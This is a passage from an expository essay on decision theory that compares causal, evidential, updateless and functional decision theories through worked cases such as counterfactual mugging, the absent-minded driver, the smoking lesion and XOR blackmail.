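The other exception is an observation to which the agent gave probability zero. If P(x) = 0, the term for x is zero whatever act the policy assigns to x. If the woman was certain that no forecast would ever predict frogs, her best policy can assign any act to that forecast. A CDT agent does not obviously do better, because she would have to divide by zero to calculate P(rain | frogs).

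Economists have tried to say how an agent should choose after such a surprise. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, models agents who have definite beliefs at every decision point, even after events that had zero prior probability. He calls these events implausible, meaning unlikely but still possible in the agent's view, and they can sometimes influence what she chooses in advance. He shows that this influence requires a departure from expected utility maximization, and he identifies the smallest departure that lets an observer recover her beliefs after an implausible event. Neither CDT nor UDT, as defined here, includes this departure.

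Any positive probability, however small, restores the agreement for a perfect reasoner, but it may not for an agent who only searches for good policies. Dai suggests that his program could approximate the best predictions by generating many random functions from histories to predictions and computing the average score of each. A mistake after a very rare history would hardly lower a function's average score, so this search could easily miss it. An updating agent who faced the rare observation would give it all her attention.

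### Several steps

In real life, what an agent observes often depends on her policy, because it depends on what she has already done. Suppose the woman hears a forecast only if she looks one up, and the trouble of doing so lowers her utility by 0.5. Then her policy affects whether she hears one.

She can solve this problem by backward induction, starting from the last decision. If she has looked up the forecast, she will follow it, so looking it up is worth 8.4 − 0.5 = 7.9. If she hasn't, she will take the umbrella, which is worth 7.7. So she should look it up. An updateless agent who compares complete plans reaches the same answer, because "look it up and follow it" beats every other plan. If looking it up reduced the value by 1 instead of 0.5, that plan would be worth 7.4, and both agents would take the umbrella without checking.

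The two conditions need a small change to cover cases like this. The probability of each new observation may depend on the policy, but only through acts the agent has already performed. The payoff may depend on the policy only through the acts she performs along the way. CDT counts these influences too, since they are ordinary causal effects.

The one-step proof then applies to each possible last decision, with the agent's whole history of observations and acts in place of x. This gives the best act after each history, and we replace each last decision with the value of that act. The decision before it then becomes the last one. We repeat the argument until we reach the first decision, and at every stage the advance plan and the later choice agree.

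This works only if the agent has perfect recall, because she must be able to tell from her history exactly where she is in the problem. If the woman forgot the forecast before reaching the door, she would have to do the same thing after either forecast, so looking it up would be useless. Her preferences must also stay the same. If a person plans in the morning to walk home but prefers a taxi by evening, her choice will differ from her plan even though no predictor is involved.

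### Older versions of the result

Statisticians and economists knew much of this long before anyone proposed UDT. Leonard Savage stated the sure-thing principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Under this principle, an agent who would prefer one act to another after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should prefer that act without knowing which is true. For example, someone who would take an umbrella whether the forecast was for rain or sun can take it without waiting for the forecast.

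The sure-thing principle is safe to use only if the agent's choice doesn't affect the event. The student who decided not to study used a version of it even though studying would have changed his chance of passing.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer applied the idea to whole plans in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). A statistician can wait for the data, update and then choose an act, which they called the extensive form of analysis. She can also choose in advance a rule that assigns an act to every possible sample, which they called the normal form. They showed that the two methods select the same acts, so she can use whichever makes the calculations easier.

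Economists call the match between plans and later choices dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff define it as the requirement that an agent's updated preferences respect the choices she made in advance for each contingency. They regard it as the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. They also note that economists assume it whenever treating a series of choices as a single choice that the agent commits to beforehand.

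Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) gives axioms that yield both expected utility and Bayesian updating, and proves how these relate to dynamic consistency. Such derivations also use a principle that economists call consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical doctrine. It requires an agent who has learned that an event happened to ignore what her acts would have led to if it hadn't. Dai's LessWrong post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (2009) discusses Ghirardato's derivation.

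This would interest someone designing an updateless theory. If the reason for updating is that it carries out the best advance plan, an agent has that reason only where updating does carry out the best plan. In Savage's framework, it always does. He treats an act as a list of outcomes, one for each state of the world. The agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual, and what she *would* do in another state doesn't affect what she gets in this one. The framework therefore assumes both conditions that the proof requires, and it doesn't cover problems that violate them.

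The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, because it splits a policy's value into a weighted sum. Under other ways of valuing risky prospects, the best plan can differ from the best choice after an observation, even in ordinary problems. Green and Park (1993), in *Bayes Contingent Plans*, found a consistency condition that a plan meets exactly when it can be explained as maximizing conditional expected utility. Plans made under Chew Soo Hong's weighted-utility theory, a rival to expected utility, do not generally meet it. According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, agents who are sensitive to ambiguity, such as those who dislike bets with unknown odds, must violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. This difficulty doesn't arise for the four theories discussed here, because they all use expected utility.

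### When the policy affects what the agent sees

The transparent Newcomb problem breaks only the condition of unaffected observations. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor has put it there if and only if the predictor forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

An agent who sees the million can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Under CDT, she takes both boxes. She also takes both under EDT, because she already knows the prediction and her act is no evidence of anything she cares about.

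Under FDT she takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, as before, that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent's function returns "one box" on the input "full", she sees a full box with probability 0.99. If it returns "both boxes", she sees one with probability 0.01. When the box is empty, she takes both boxes and gets the $1,000. The two outputs are therefore worth:

- one box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
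- both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Their own total for taking both boxes contains a misprint, and their formula at this point also includes OBS = full as a condition, though their calculation rightly ignores it.)

The FDT agent can see the million, but she still evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that, if she did, she would probably have seen an empty box. In the umbrella case, not updating was harmless because her policy had no influence on the forecast. Here, her policy determines what she sees 99 times out of 100. MacAskill's case Bomb has the same feature, but the bad outcome is worse than an empty box.

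As in the original Newcomb problem, a slight violation of the condition need not change what the theories recommend. If the predictor is right with probability q, the policy of taking only one box when you see that it is full is better only if q is above about 0.50025. If the predictor is more accurate than a coin toss but below that threshold, all the theories still recommend taking both boxes.

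Yudkowsky and Soares defend the FDT verdict partly by appeal to advance planning. CDT and EDT agents, if warned in time, would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is rational to act predictably as if one had. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box, which is a strange thing for a rational agent to want. In an ordinary problem, free information can never have a negative expected value, because the policies the agent can follow with it include all those that ignore it, and updating leads her to the best of them. For the woman with the umbrella, a free forecast raises the value of her best policy from 7.7 to 8.4.

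Causal theorists can resist the argument from binding in the same way as in the original problem. Some, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself now to an act that would be irrational to perform later.

The exception for observations of probability zero also changes once the policy affects what the agent sees. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a version of the game of chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before making her own. If the predictor dares, Alice does better by swerving. But if her policy is to dare even then, the predictor foresees this and swerves, which is the best result for her. If the predictor is perfect, Alice never sees it dare under this policy. In an ordinary problem, an instruction for a situation that never arises has no effect, but here Alice's instruction prevents the situation from arising.

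### When the payoff depends on what she would have done

Counterfactual mugging meets the condition that observations are unaffected but violates the condition of separate payoffs. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

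Nothing she does affects the coin. What she receives after heads, however, depends on what her policy prescribes after tails. With a perfect predictor, and with utility measured in dollars, the two policies are worth:

- pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refuse after tails: $0

UDT and FDT both recommend paying. FDT does so because the agent intervenes on the output for "tails" without ruling out heads. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because an agent who updates on tails gives heads probability zero, which makes paying worth −$100 and refusing worth $0.

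In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models this case as a short program, with heads and tails swapped. His agent has to examine the predictor's subroutine to estimate its accuracy, and pays only if paying makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. With the figures above, the increase must exceed one percentage point. If the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

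The same kind of problem arises when the neighbour pays the woman on a dry morning for what she would have done on a wet one. In both cases, what the agent does in one situation earns her a reward in another. An agent in the situation that requires a sacrifice may reasonably ask why she should make it for a reward she now knows she won't receive.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, thinks an agent has no reason to do something just because an earlier self would have planned it. He follows Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at different times as separate decision-makers, just as different people are. If so, a conflict between her plan and her later choice is like a disagreement between two people, and doesn't show that either is irrational. *Coherent Care* contrasts two ways of understanding a decision problem, as advising an agent who has already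 reached the decision or as designing an agent in advance. The essay finds some merit in both but argues that design fits the notion of a decision problem much better. In counterfactual mugging, the designer would want an agent who pays, while an adviser who arrives after the coin has landed can only tell the agent that paying costs $100.

In an ordinary problem, the designer and the adviser recommend the same act, so this choice never arises. One can therefore accept the proof of agreement without deciding whether rationality requires dynamic consistency.

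An updateless agent also has to decide *when* the policy should have been chosen. If she takes the moment before the toss, paying is worth $4,950. If she takes a moment at which she already knew that the coin had landed tails, it is worth −$100. Writers in this area disagree about where to start:

- The philosopher Christopher Meacham, whose theory Barnett compares with policy-based causal decision theory, starts from the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence at all. Barnett objects that Meacham gives little reason to use them.
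- *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers commitments that an agent makes retroactively, from about the time she came into existence and knew the basic facts about the universe. She makes them retroactively because she couldn't have thought through every possible commitment at birth.
- *Open-minded updatelessness* uses the perspective from which the agent decides to become updateless, which it calls time 0.

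In an ordinary problem, the starting point makes no difference as long as the woman's later probabilities come from her earlier ones by updating. Starting later only removes some terms from the sum and rescales the others. She therefore does equally well whether she chooses her umbrella policy before or after she hears the forecast.

### When the agent doesn't know where she is

The proof for decisions with several steps assumed perfect recall. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a well-known case without it, the absent-minded driver. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to her. If she leaves at the first exit, she ends up in a dangerous district, which is worth 0. If she passes both, she has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when she reaches one she can't remember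 whether she has already passed another.

She makes the same observation at both exits, so any policy has to treat them alike. Always leaving gets her 0 and always continuing gets her 1. She can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

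This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An updateless driver therefore continues with probability 2/3.

The earlier proof doesn't apply because the driver can make the same observation twice on one journey. The act that the policy assigns to "I am at an exit" affects the payoff at both exits, so the plan's value no longer splits into one term for each act. Whether CDT agrees with the plan depends on what the driver believes about where she is.

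Suppose she expects to follow the plan. Over many journeys she would always reach the first exit, and would reach the second on two journeys in three. For every three arrivals at the first exit there are two at the second, so it is natural for her to put probability 3/5 on being at the first. A CDT driver asks what her act at *this* exit will cause, and takes her behaviour at the other as given. If she is at the first exit and continues, she will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and pass it with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Her options are therefore worth:

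- continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Since the two are equal, she has no reason to depart from the plan. (The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over arrivals at exits, and journeys that reach the second exit count twice.)

Because she is indifferent, CDT doesn't require her to continue with probability 2/3. But that plan, which UDT recommends, is the only one a CDT driver can expect to follow without wanting to change it. Suppose she plans to continue with probability p and again sets her probability of being at the first exit at 1/(1 + p). Then continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) and leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p), so she would rather continue if p is below 2/3 and rather leave if p is above 2/3.

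Piccione and Rubinstein presented the case as a paradox because a different calculation makes her want to abandon the plan. Suppose the driver updates to 3/5 but treats her present choice as fixing what she does at both exits. She would then maximize

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The maximum is at p = 1/3. Continuing with that probability seems to be worth 1.8 to her, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But if she adopted that probability as her plan for every journey, she would average only 1.

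Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that a driver at an exit can decide only what to do there. She has to take her choice at the other exit as given, as the CDT driver does. The paradoxical calculation counts the second exit twice, once in her probability of 2/5 for being there already and again in the consequences of continuing from the first. An agent can update on where she might be and consider only her present act, or she can decline to update and consider every act her policy controls. In this case both methods support the same plan, and the error comes from mixing them. An FDT agent who imagines her function's output changing at both exits must therefore not also weight the exits by 3/5 and 2/5.

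The match between UDT and CDT also depends on how the driver forms beliefs about her location. If she expected to follow the plan but thought the exits equally likely, continuing would be worth 1.5 and leaving would be worth 2, so a CDT driver would leave. The philosopher R. A. Briggs found in 2010 that a causal agent can avoid a set of bets that guarantees a loss if she forms these beliefs by roughly the rule that gives the driver a probability of 3/5, and that an evidential agent needs a different rule. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since shown that a causal agent who uses the first rule can always accept the plan that is best in advance.

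An agent who follows CDT may also accept plans that are worse than the best one. Suppose someone asks her the same question twice and makes her forget the first time. She receives 10 if she answers "yes" both times, 5 if she answers "no" both times, and 0 if her answers differ. The best plan is to say "yes" both times. But if she is confident that she says "no" on the other occasion, she expects 0 from saying "yes" now and 5 from saying "no", so under CDT she says "no". Under UDT she says "yes", because any policy gives the same answer on two occasions that she can't tell apart.

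## Comparison by cases: where FDT sides with causal against evidential decision theory

FDT gives the same verdict as CDT in cases where something correlates with the agent's act but doesn't depend on how she decides, just as it did when the predictor went by eye colour. FDT's advocates use these cases to argue that it differs from EDT, although both theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

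### The smoking lesion

The best-known case, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, is set in a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (The AI Alignment Forum's entry *smoking lesion* calls this needlessly confusing, because it inverts what everyone knows about smoking, and suggests a story about toxoplasmosis instead.)

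The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw that a problem like this has the same probabilities and payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and cancer to an empty box. Under EDT, refraining is therefore worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so the agent refrains. Under CDT she smokes, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000.

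Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. An FDT agent takes one box and smokes. To show that this isn't arbitrary, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a test from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, in which a CDT agent can bind herself in advance. She will bind herself to take one box if she can do so before the prediction, because that makes the predictor likely to fill the box. But she won't bind herself to refuse cigarettes, however early the offer comes, because that wouldn't improve her chance of survival. So a causal agent who is asked early enough also treats the predictor and the lesion differently.

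The essay *Counterfactuals* points out that the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, just as the agent's brain causes both the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. It asks why we should then imagine the prediction changing along with the choice, but not the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor reasons about the agent's decision and a lesion does not, and their formal treatment makes this more precise.

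They suppose that the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. With it she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. Since an FDT agent's decision function takes her values as an input, there are two functions that might be controlling her body, and the lesion determines which one does. She can't tell by introspection. Suppose that she does have the lesion, so that the smoker's function is the one running. To evaluate smoking, she imagines that this function outputs "smoke". This changes what she does if she has the lesion, but it doesn't change whether she has it. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion and q her probability that the other function would output "smoke". Her options are worth:

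- smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance of escaping it without the lesion. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

A CDT agent intervenes on the act itself, whichever function produces it, so she counts the whole $1,000. An FDT agent counts less because, if she has no lesion, the function she is reasoning about isn't the one that produces her act. If p is 0.2, smoking is better by $1,000 under CDT and by only $200 under FDT. In the weather forecast case, FDT likewise multiplied the difference between two acts by the probability of the observation. Here the love of smoking corresponds to the observation, except that the agent doesn't notice it.

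The smaller gain doesn't change the verdict as long as smoking is worth the same with or without the lesion. But the theories disagree if smoking gives people without the lesion a reaction that costs them $1,500. With p at 0.2, a CDT agent who doesn't know which kind of person she is expects 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $500 = −$200 from smoking, and refrains. An FDT agent still expects to gain $200, and smokes. The earlier proof of agreement doesn't cover this variant, because it relies on the agent doing whatever her decision function outputs. In this model, she does what the smoker's function outputs only if she has the lesion.

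### The tickle defence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the case "badly confused", include it for its historical importance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is contrived to make someone choose without knowing what she wants. They add that the problem gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If everyone around her also follows EDT, nobody smokes, and smoking can't correlate with anything. For her probabilities to be accurate, she must live among people who decide in some other way, without knowing that they do.

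Eells used the point about self-knowledge to defend EDT. He argued that a thoughtful agent always has a tickle, an advance sign of the hidden state, in her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause.

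Suppose that only people with the lesion love smoking, and that the agent notices that she loves it. She now knows that she has a 99% chance of cancer whatever she chooses. Under EDT, smoking is still worth $11,000, but refraining is worth only $10,000 because it is no longer a sign of health, so she smokes. Schwarz thinks that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have shown convincingly that any medical problem in which EDT goes wrong would have to be highly unusual. The lesion would have to influence her choice in a way she couldn't detect by examining her beliefs and desires, for example by changing how she reasons from them.

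The defence also applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor works from the agent's beliefs and desires. Self-knowledge will then lead an EDT agent to take both boxes, so an evidentialist who wants the million can't use the defence in every case.

Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument doesn't make clear whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent starts with or those she reaches by deliberating. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, said they were the ones she reaches by deliberating. Skyrms then showed that, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, deliberation doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger offers a different model of deliberation that avoids Skyrms's objection. In that model, the two theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

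### The cosmic ray

An agent who thinks something may interfere with her decision seems to be in that position. In a simpler choice between $1 and $100, an agent who is certain of taking the $1 never considers the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares devised their cosmic ray problem to answer a defence of EDT in that simpler case.

Schwarz doubts that EDT has even this consequence. He says many writers have denied that an act with zero probability lacks an expected utility, and he sees no reason to rank an act last because its expected utility is undefined. But the standard defence is that nobody can be completely certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100.

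In the new problem, there is a tiny chance that a ray will reverse the agent's decision. If she learns that this has happened, she must have a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she is sure she will decide on the $1. Only a ray could then make her take the $100, so under EDT taking it is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected, and on the rare occasions when a ray makes her take the $100, she does end up $900 poorer.

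Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had sketched a similar agent that does the best thing only when a ray hits it and would then pay to have itself reset. They think the problem is more fundamental than undefined probabilities. When an EDT agent supposes that she has done something, she also considers what might have caused her to do it, even though that is irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

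An evidentialist can reply that this agent takes the $1 only if she is already extraordinarily sure that she will make that foolish choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and she thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that she will decide on the $100 of her own accord. If she takes the $100, her own decision is about ten times as likely as a ray to be the reason, so the probability of a ray is about 1/11. Taking the $100 is then worth about $100 − $91 = $9, which is still more than $1.

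That reply seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Under EDT, an agent can have a reason to do something foolish just because she is sure enough that she will do it. A CDT agent has no such reason, since her probability of a ray is one in a million whichever bill she imagines taking. She takes the $100, which is better by $99. An FDT agent also takes the $100, but she calculates the advantage as about a fiftieth of a cent less, because she intervenes on the decision and a ray might reverse it.

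### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a case in which self-knowledge would not help EDT. Their agent is a program that trades shares. It puts the chance of a company scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains all this.

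Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner, a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000, and a letter asking for $1,000. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is. (In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The letter contains no threat.) Suppose that the homeowner put the chance of termites at 1% before any letter came. What happens then depends on her policy:

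| Her policy if a letter comes | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

When the letter comes, a homeowner who follows EDT reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has them and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. Knowing her own mind doesn't help her, because the link between paying and termites comes from how the predictor decided when to write, not from a hidden cause of her act. Knowing in advance that she will pay doesn't help either, since she will still be glad to do it. The predictor can therefore collect from an EDT agent whenever her house has no termites. With the original figures, a program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

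Under CDT she refuses, because paying costs $1,000 and does nothing about termites. Under FDT she compares the two rows of the table. A policy of paying loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average. A policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average, so she refuses under FDT too.

The proof of agreement doesn't explain why CDT and FDT agree here, because XOR blackmail violates both of the proof's conditions. Her policy affects whether she gets a letter, since the chance of getting one is 99% if she would pay and 1% if she would refuse. Once a letter has come, she can also infer from her policy whether the house has termites, whereas in an ordinary problem her policy would matter only through the act. CDT and FDT still agree because her policy has no influence on the termites and the letter itself doesn't make her better or worse off. The proof's conditions are therefore sufficient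 for agreement but not necessary.

### Two routes to the same refusal

Suppose the homeowner has termites, receives the letter, and refuses to pay. A CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and she would be $1,000 poorer. But then the letter would have been false, and the predictor, who is never wrong, would have made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter. She would still have had termites, but nobody would have asked her for money.

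Yudkowsky and Soares see the same defect here that leads CDT agents to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say a CDT agent imagines that predictors fail exactly when she makes her present choice. They also say she imagines something impossible, that her body does one thing while her decision function outputs another. Schwarz denies this, saying that a causal theorist who asks what would happen if someone took one box can imagine that the person's decision function also outputs "one box". This removes the impossibility, but the imagined predictor is still mistaken.

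The FDT agent's reasoning is also odd because, as Schwarz points out, FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. If the house has termites, the FDT agent evaluates paying by imagining that no letter came and that she paid nobody.

The two agents refuse to pay for different reasons. The CDT agent wants to keep the $1,000 she would otherwise send today. The FDT agent considers that a policy of paying would cost her $1,000 if the house were sound, so her expected gain from refusing is only 0.99 × $1,000.

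One small change to the story makes the verdicts differ. Suppose the predictor encloses a $5,000 cheque with every letter, which the homeowner keeps whatever she does. A CDT agent who opens the letter already has the cheque, so she still refuses to pay. An FDT agent pays, because a policy of paying makes her more likely to receive the letter. Leaving out the termites, which cost the same under either policy, paying is worth 0.99 × ($5,000 − $1,000) = $3,960 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $5,000 = $50.

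In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she foresees payment. CDT and EDT agents pay because the program is already running. An FDT agent refuses because the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never started the program.

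### The evidentialist's reply

Schwarz says that neither EDT nor CDT is commonly agreed to be faulty, and an evidentialist needn't accept that paying the predictor is a mistake. Everyone who receives the letter and pays loses $1,000, while everyone who receives it and refuses loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent can ask the refusers why they aren't rich, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem often ask those who take both.

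Advocates of FDT will answer that the comparison should include the people who got no letter, and that refusers then do better, losing $10,000 on average while payers lose $10,990. This is consistent with their treatment of the transparent Newcomb problem, where they also average over people who see an empty box. But Schwarz argues that there is no neutral measure of success, because each side counts the kind of dependence that its own theory recognizes.

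In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) present a case against EDT that they think is clearer and that involves no strange predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever the light is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory. He now sees red, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

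If John doesn't pay, he should think torture 90% likely. If he does pay, either both lights are red, with the second rigged and so uninformative, or the first is green and the second red, and they cancel out. Torture is 90% likely in the first case and 50% likely in the second, so his estimate falls somewhere between. (It is about 87% if he weights the rounds as the absent-minded driver weighted the exits.) An EDT agent who dreads torture enough will pay to get this lower estimate, though paying changes only what he believes. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar, because neither paying nor being disposed to pay influences the coin.

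Isaacs and Levinstein use the case to support the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". They think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because FDT also recommends taking only one box and does so without managing the news. FDT shares CDT's verdicts in these cases because an FDT agent calculates as a CDT agent does, except that she counts more things as under her influence.

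They admit that their argument depends on how John should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying brings no better news. They also accept that EDT's verdict would plausibly change if EDT allowed only choices that still look best to an agent who expects to make them.

### What a list of cases can show

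One case is enough to show that two theories differ, no matter who chose it. The cosmic ray problem therefore shows that FDT is not EDT as usually formulated, even if the problem's agent is unlikely.

The cases are much weaker evidence that FDT agrees with CDT in general. Critics of EDT designed them as counterexamples to it, so they looked for problems where CDT's verdict seemed right and had no reason to look for ones where CDT and FDT disagree. Two small changes to published cases, the reaction to smoking and the enclosed cheque, make CDT and FDT disagree. Several of the cases also aren't ordinary problems. For example, XOR blackmail has a predictor, and John loses his memory. The cosmic ray problem is the closest to an ordinary one, but the earlier proof is already a better reason than the example to expect agreement there, apart from the tiny chance of a reversal.

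Some of the cases also do not separate FDT from an updateless form of EDT. Suppose that the homeowner chooses her policy before any letter comes, and evaluates each policy by what it is evidence for. Neither policy is evidence of termites, so she compares a loss of $10,990 if she pays with a loss of $10,000 if she refuses, and refuses. If John plans before the coin toss, paying leaves his chance of torture at 50% and costs him money. An updateless evidentialist therefore gives the same answers as CDT and FDT in both cases, which suggests that the trouble comes from combining EDT with updating. An updateless evidentialist can also handle the lesion this way if she chooses a rule for what to do when she craves a cigarette, because the lesion affects the craving and not the rule.

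Planning doesn't help with the cosmic ray, since that agent observes nothing before she chooses. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope to replace the intervention on the decision function with an ordinary conditional probability, which would give "an evidential version of FDT". Nobody has yet defined the probabilities this theory would need, and they raise the problem of logical counterfactuals again.

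## Computational models: formal agents, learners and simulated evolution

The proofs of agreement assume that the agent has the right graph and calculates correctly from it. A programmed agent has to do that calculation or learn from experience which acts lead to good results. The theories usually still agree on ordinary problems, but one straightforward implementation of UDT goes wrong even in a choice between $5 and $10.

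### Causal and evidential agents over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, wrote CDT and EDT as programs for an agent who alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state of the world, such as an infection, can influence both her actions and her observations. Her model of the world gives probabilities for all three.

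When a causal agent and an evidential agent evaluate the next act, they differ only in how likely they think each hidden state s is:

- causal: P(s | history)
- evidential: P(s | history, next act)

EDT also has another natural extension, in which the agent conditions on her whole future policy instead of her next act. CDT doesn't divide in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all her future acts gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because an act that has been cut off from its causes is no evidence about them. (The result is still CDT and not UDT, since intervening on acts leaves any predictor's forecast as it was.)

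One of their examples involves a parasite that infects half the population and makes people fond of cats. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time, and healthy people 20%. The agent can see a doctor, which costs 4 and cures her if she is infected. If she doesn't go, she may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Untreated illness costs 10. Healthy people always meet a kitten, and infected people meet one a fifth of the time. Seeing the doctor is worth −4 under every theory. Skipping the doctor is worth:

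- −4.4 to the causal agent, who would pet any kitten she met
- about −4.3 to the evidential agent who conditions on her next act
- about −3.5 to the evidential agent who conditions on her policy

So only the last of them stays away from the doctor. Before she has met a kitten, she takes her plan not to pet kittens as evidence that she is healthy.

The causal formula and the next-act formula agree whenever the next act is independent of the hidden state given the history, as it is when there is only one possible hidden state. This is the same condition that made EDT match CDT for a single choice. If both agents already knew from a test whether they were infected, they would see the doctor if ill, and otherwise skip the doctor and pet the kitten.

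According to Everitt and colleagues, the policy-conditioning agent may still disagree after this. In the umbrella example, suppose the woman knows that she is forgetful, and gives herself only a 50% chance of taking the umbrella after a forecast of rain, but a 90% chance of leaving it at home after a dry forecast. When she conditions on doing what the best policy prescribes, her probability for a forecast of rain falls from 0.38 to about 0.25, because she is more likely to follow the policy when the forecast is dry. She would therefore undervalue anything that was useful only after a forecast of rain, even though no hidden factor links her habits to the weather.

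Everitt and colleagues also show that, for any of these models, one can build another with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for acts and observations. Evidential agents behave the same way in both models, but a causal agent may not, because her choice depends on which uncertainties the modeller put into the hidden state and which into later chance events. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making this division. They left out timeless and updateless decision theory because they thought nobody had yet explicitly formalized either.

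### An agent that searches for proofs

Dai's agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to judge what would follow from each output. Later writers replaced the intuition with a search for proofs. Their agent uses its own program and the world's to try to prove statements of the form "if I output a, the utility is u", then chooses the output with the highest utility. Modal UDT, one version of this approach, expresses the agent and the world in provability logic, a branch of modal logic that deals with what a set of axioms can prove.

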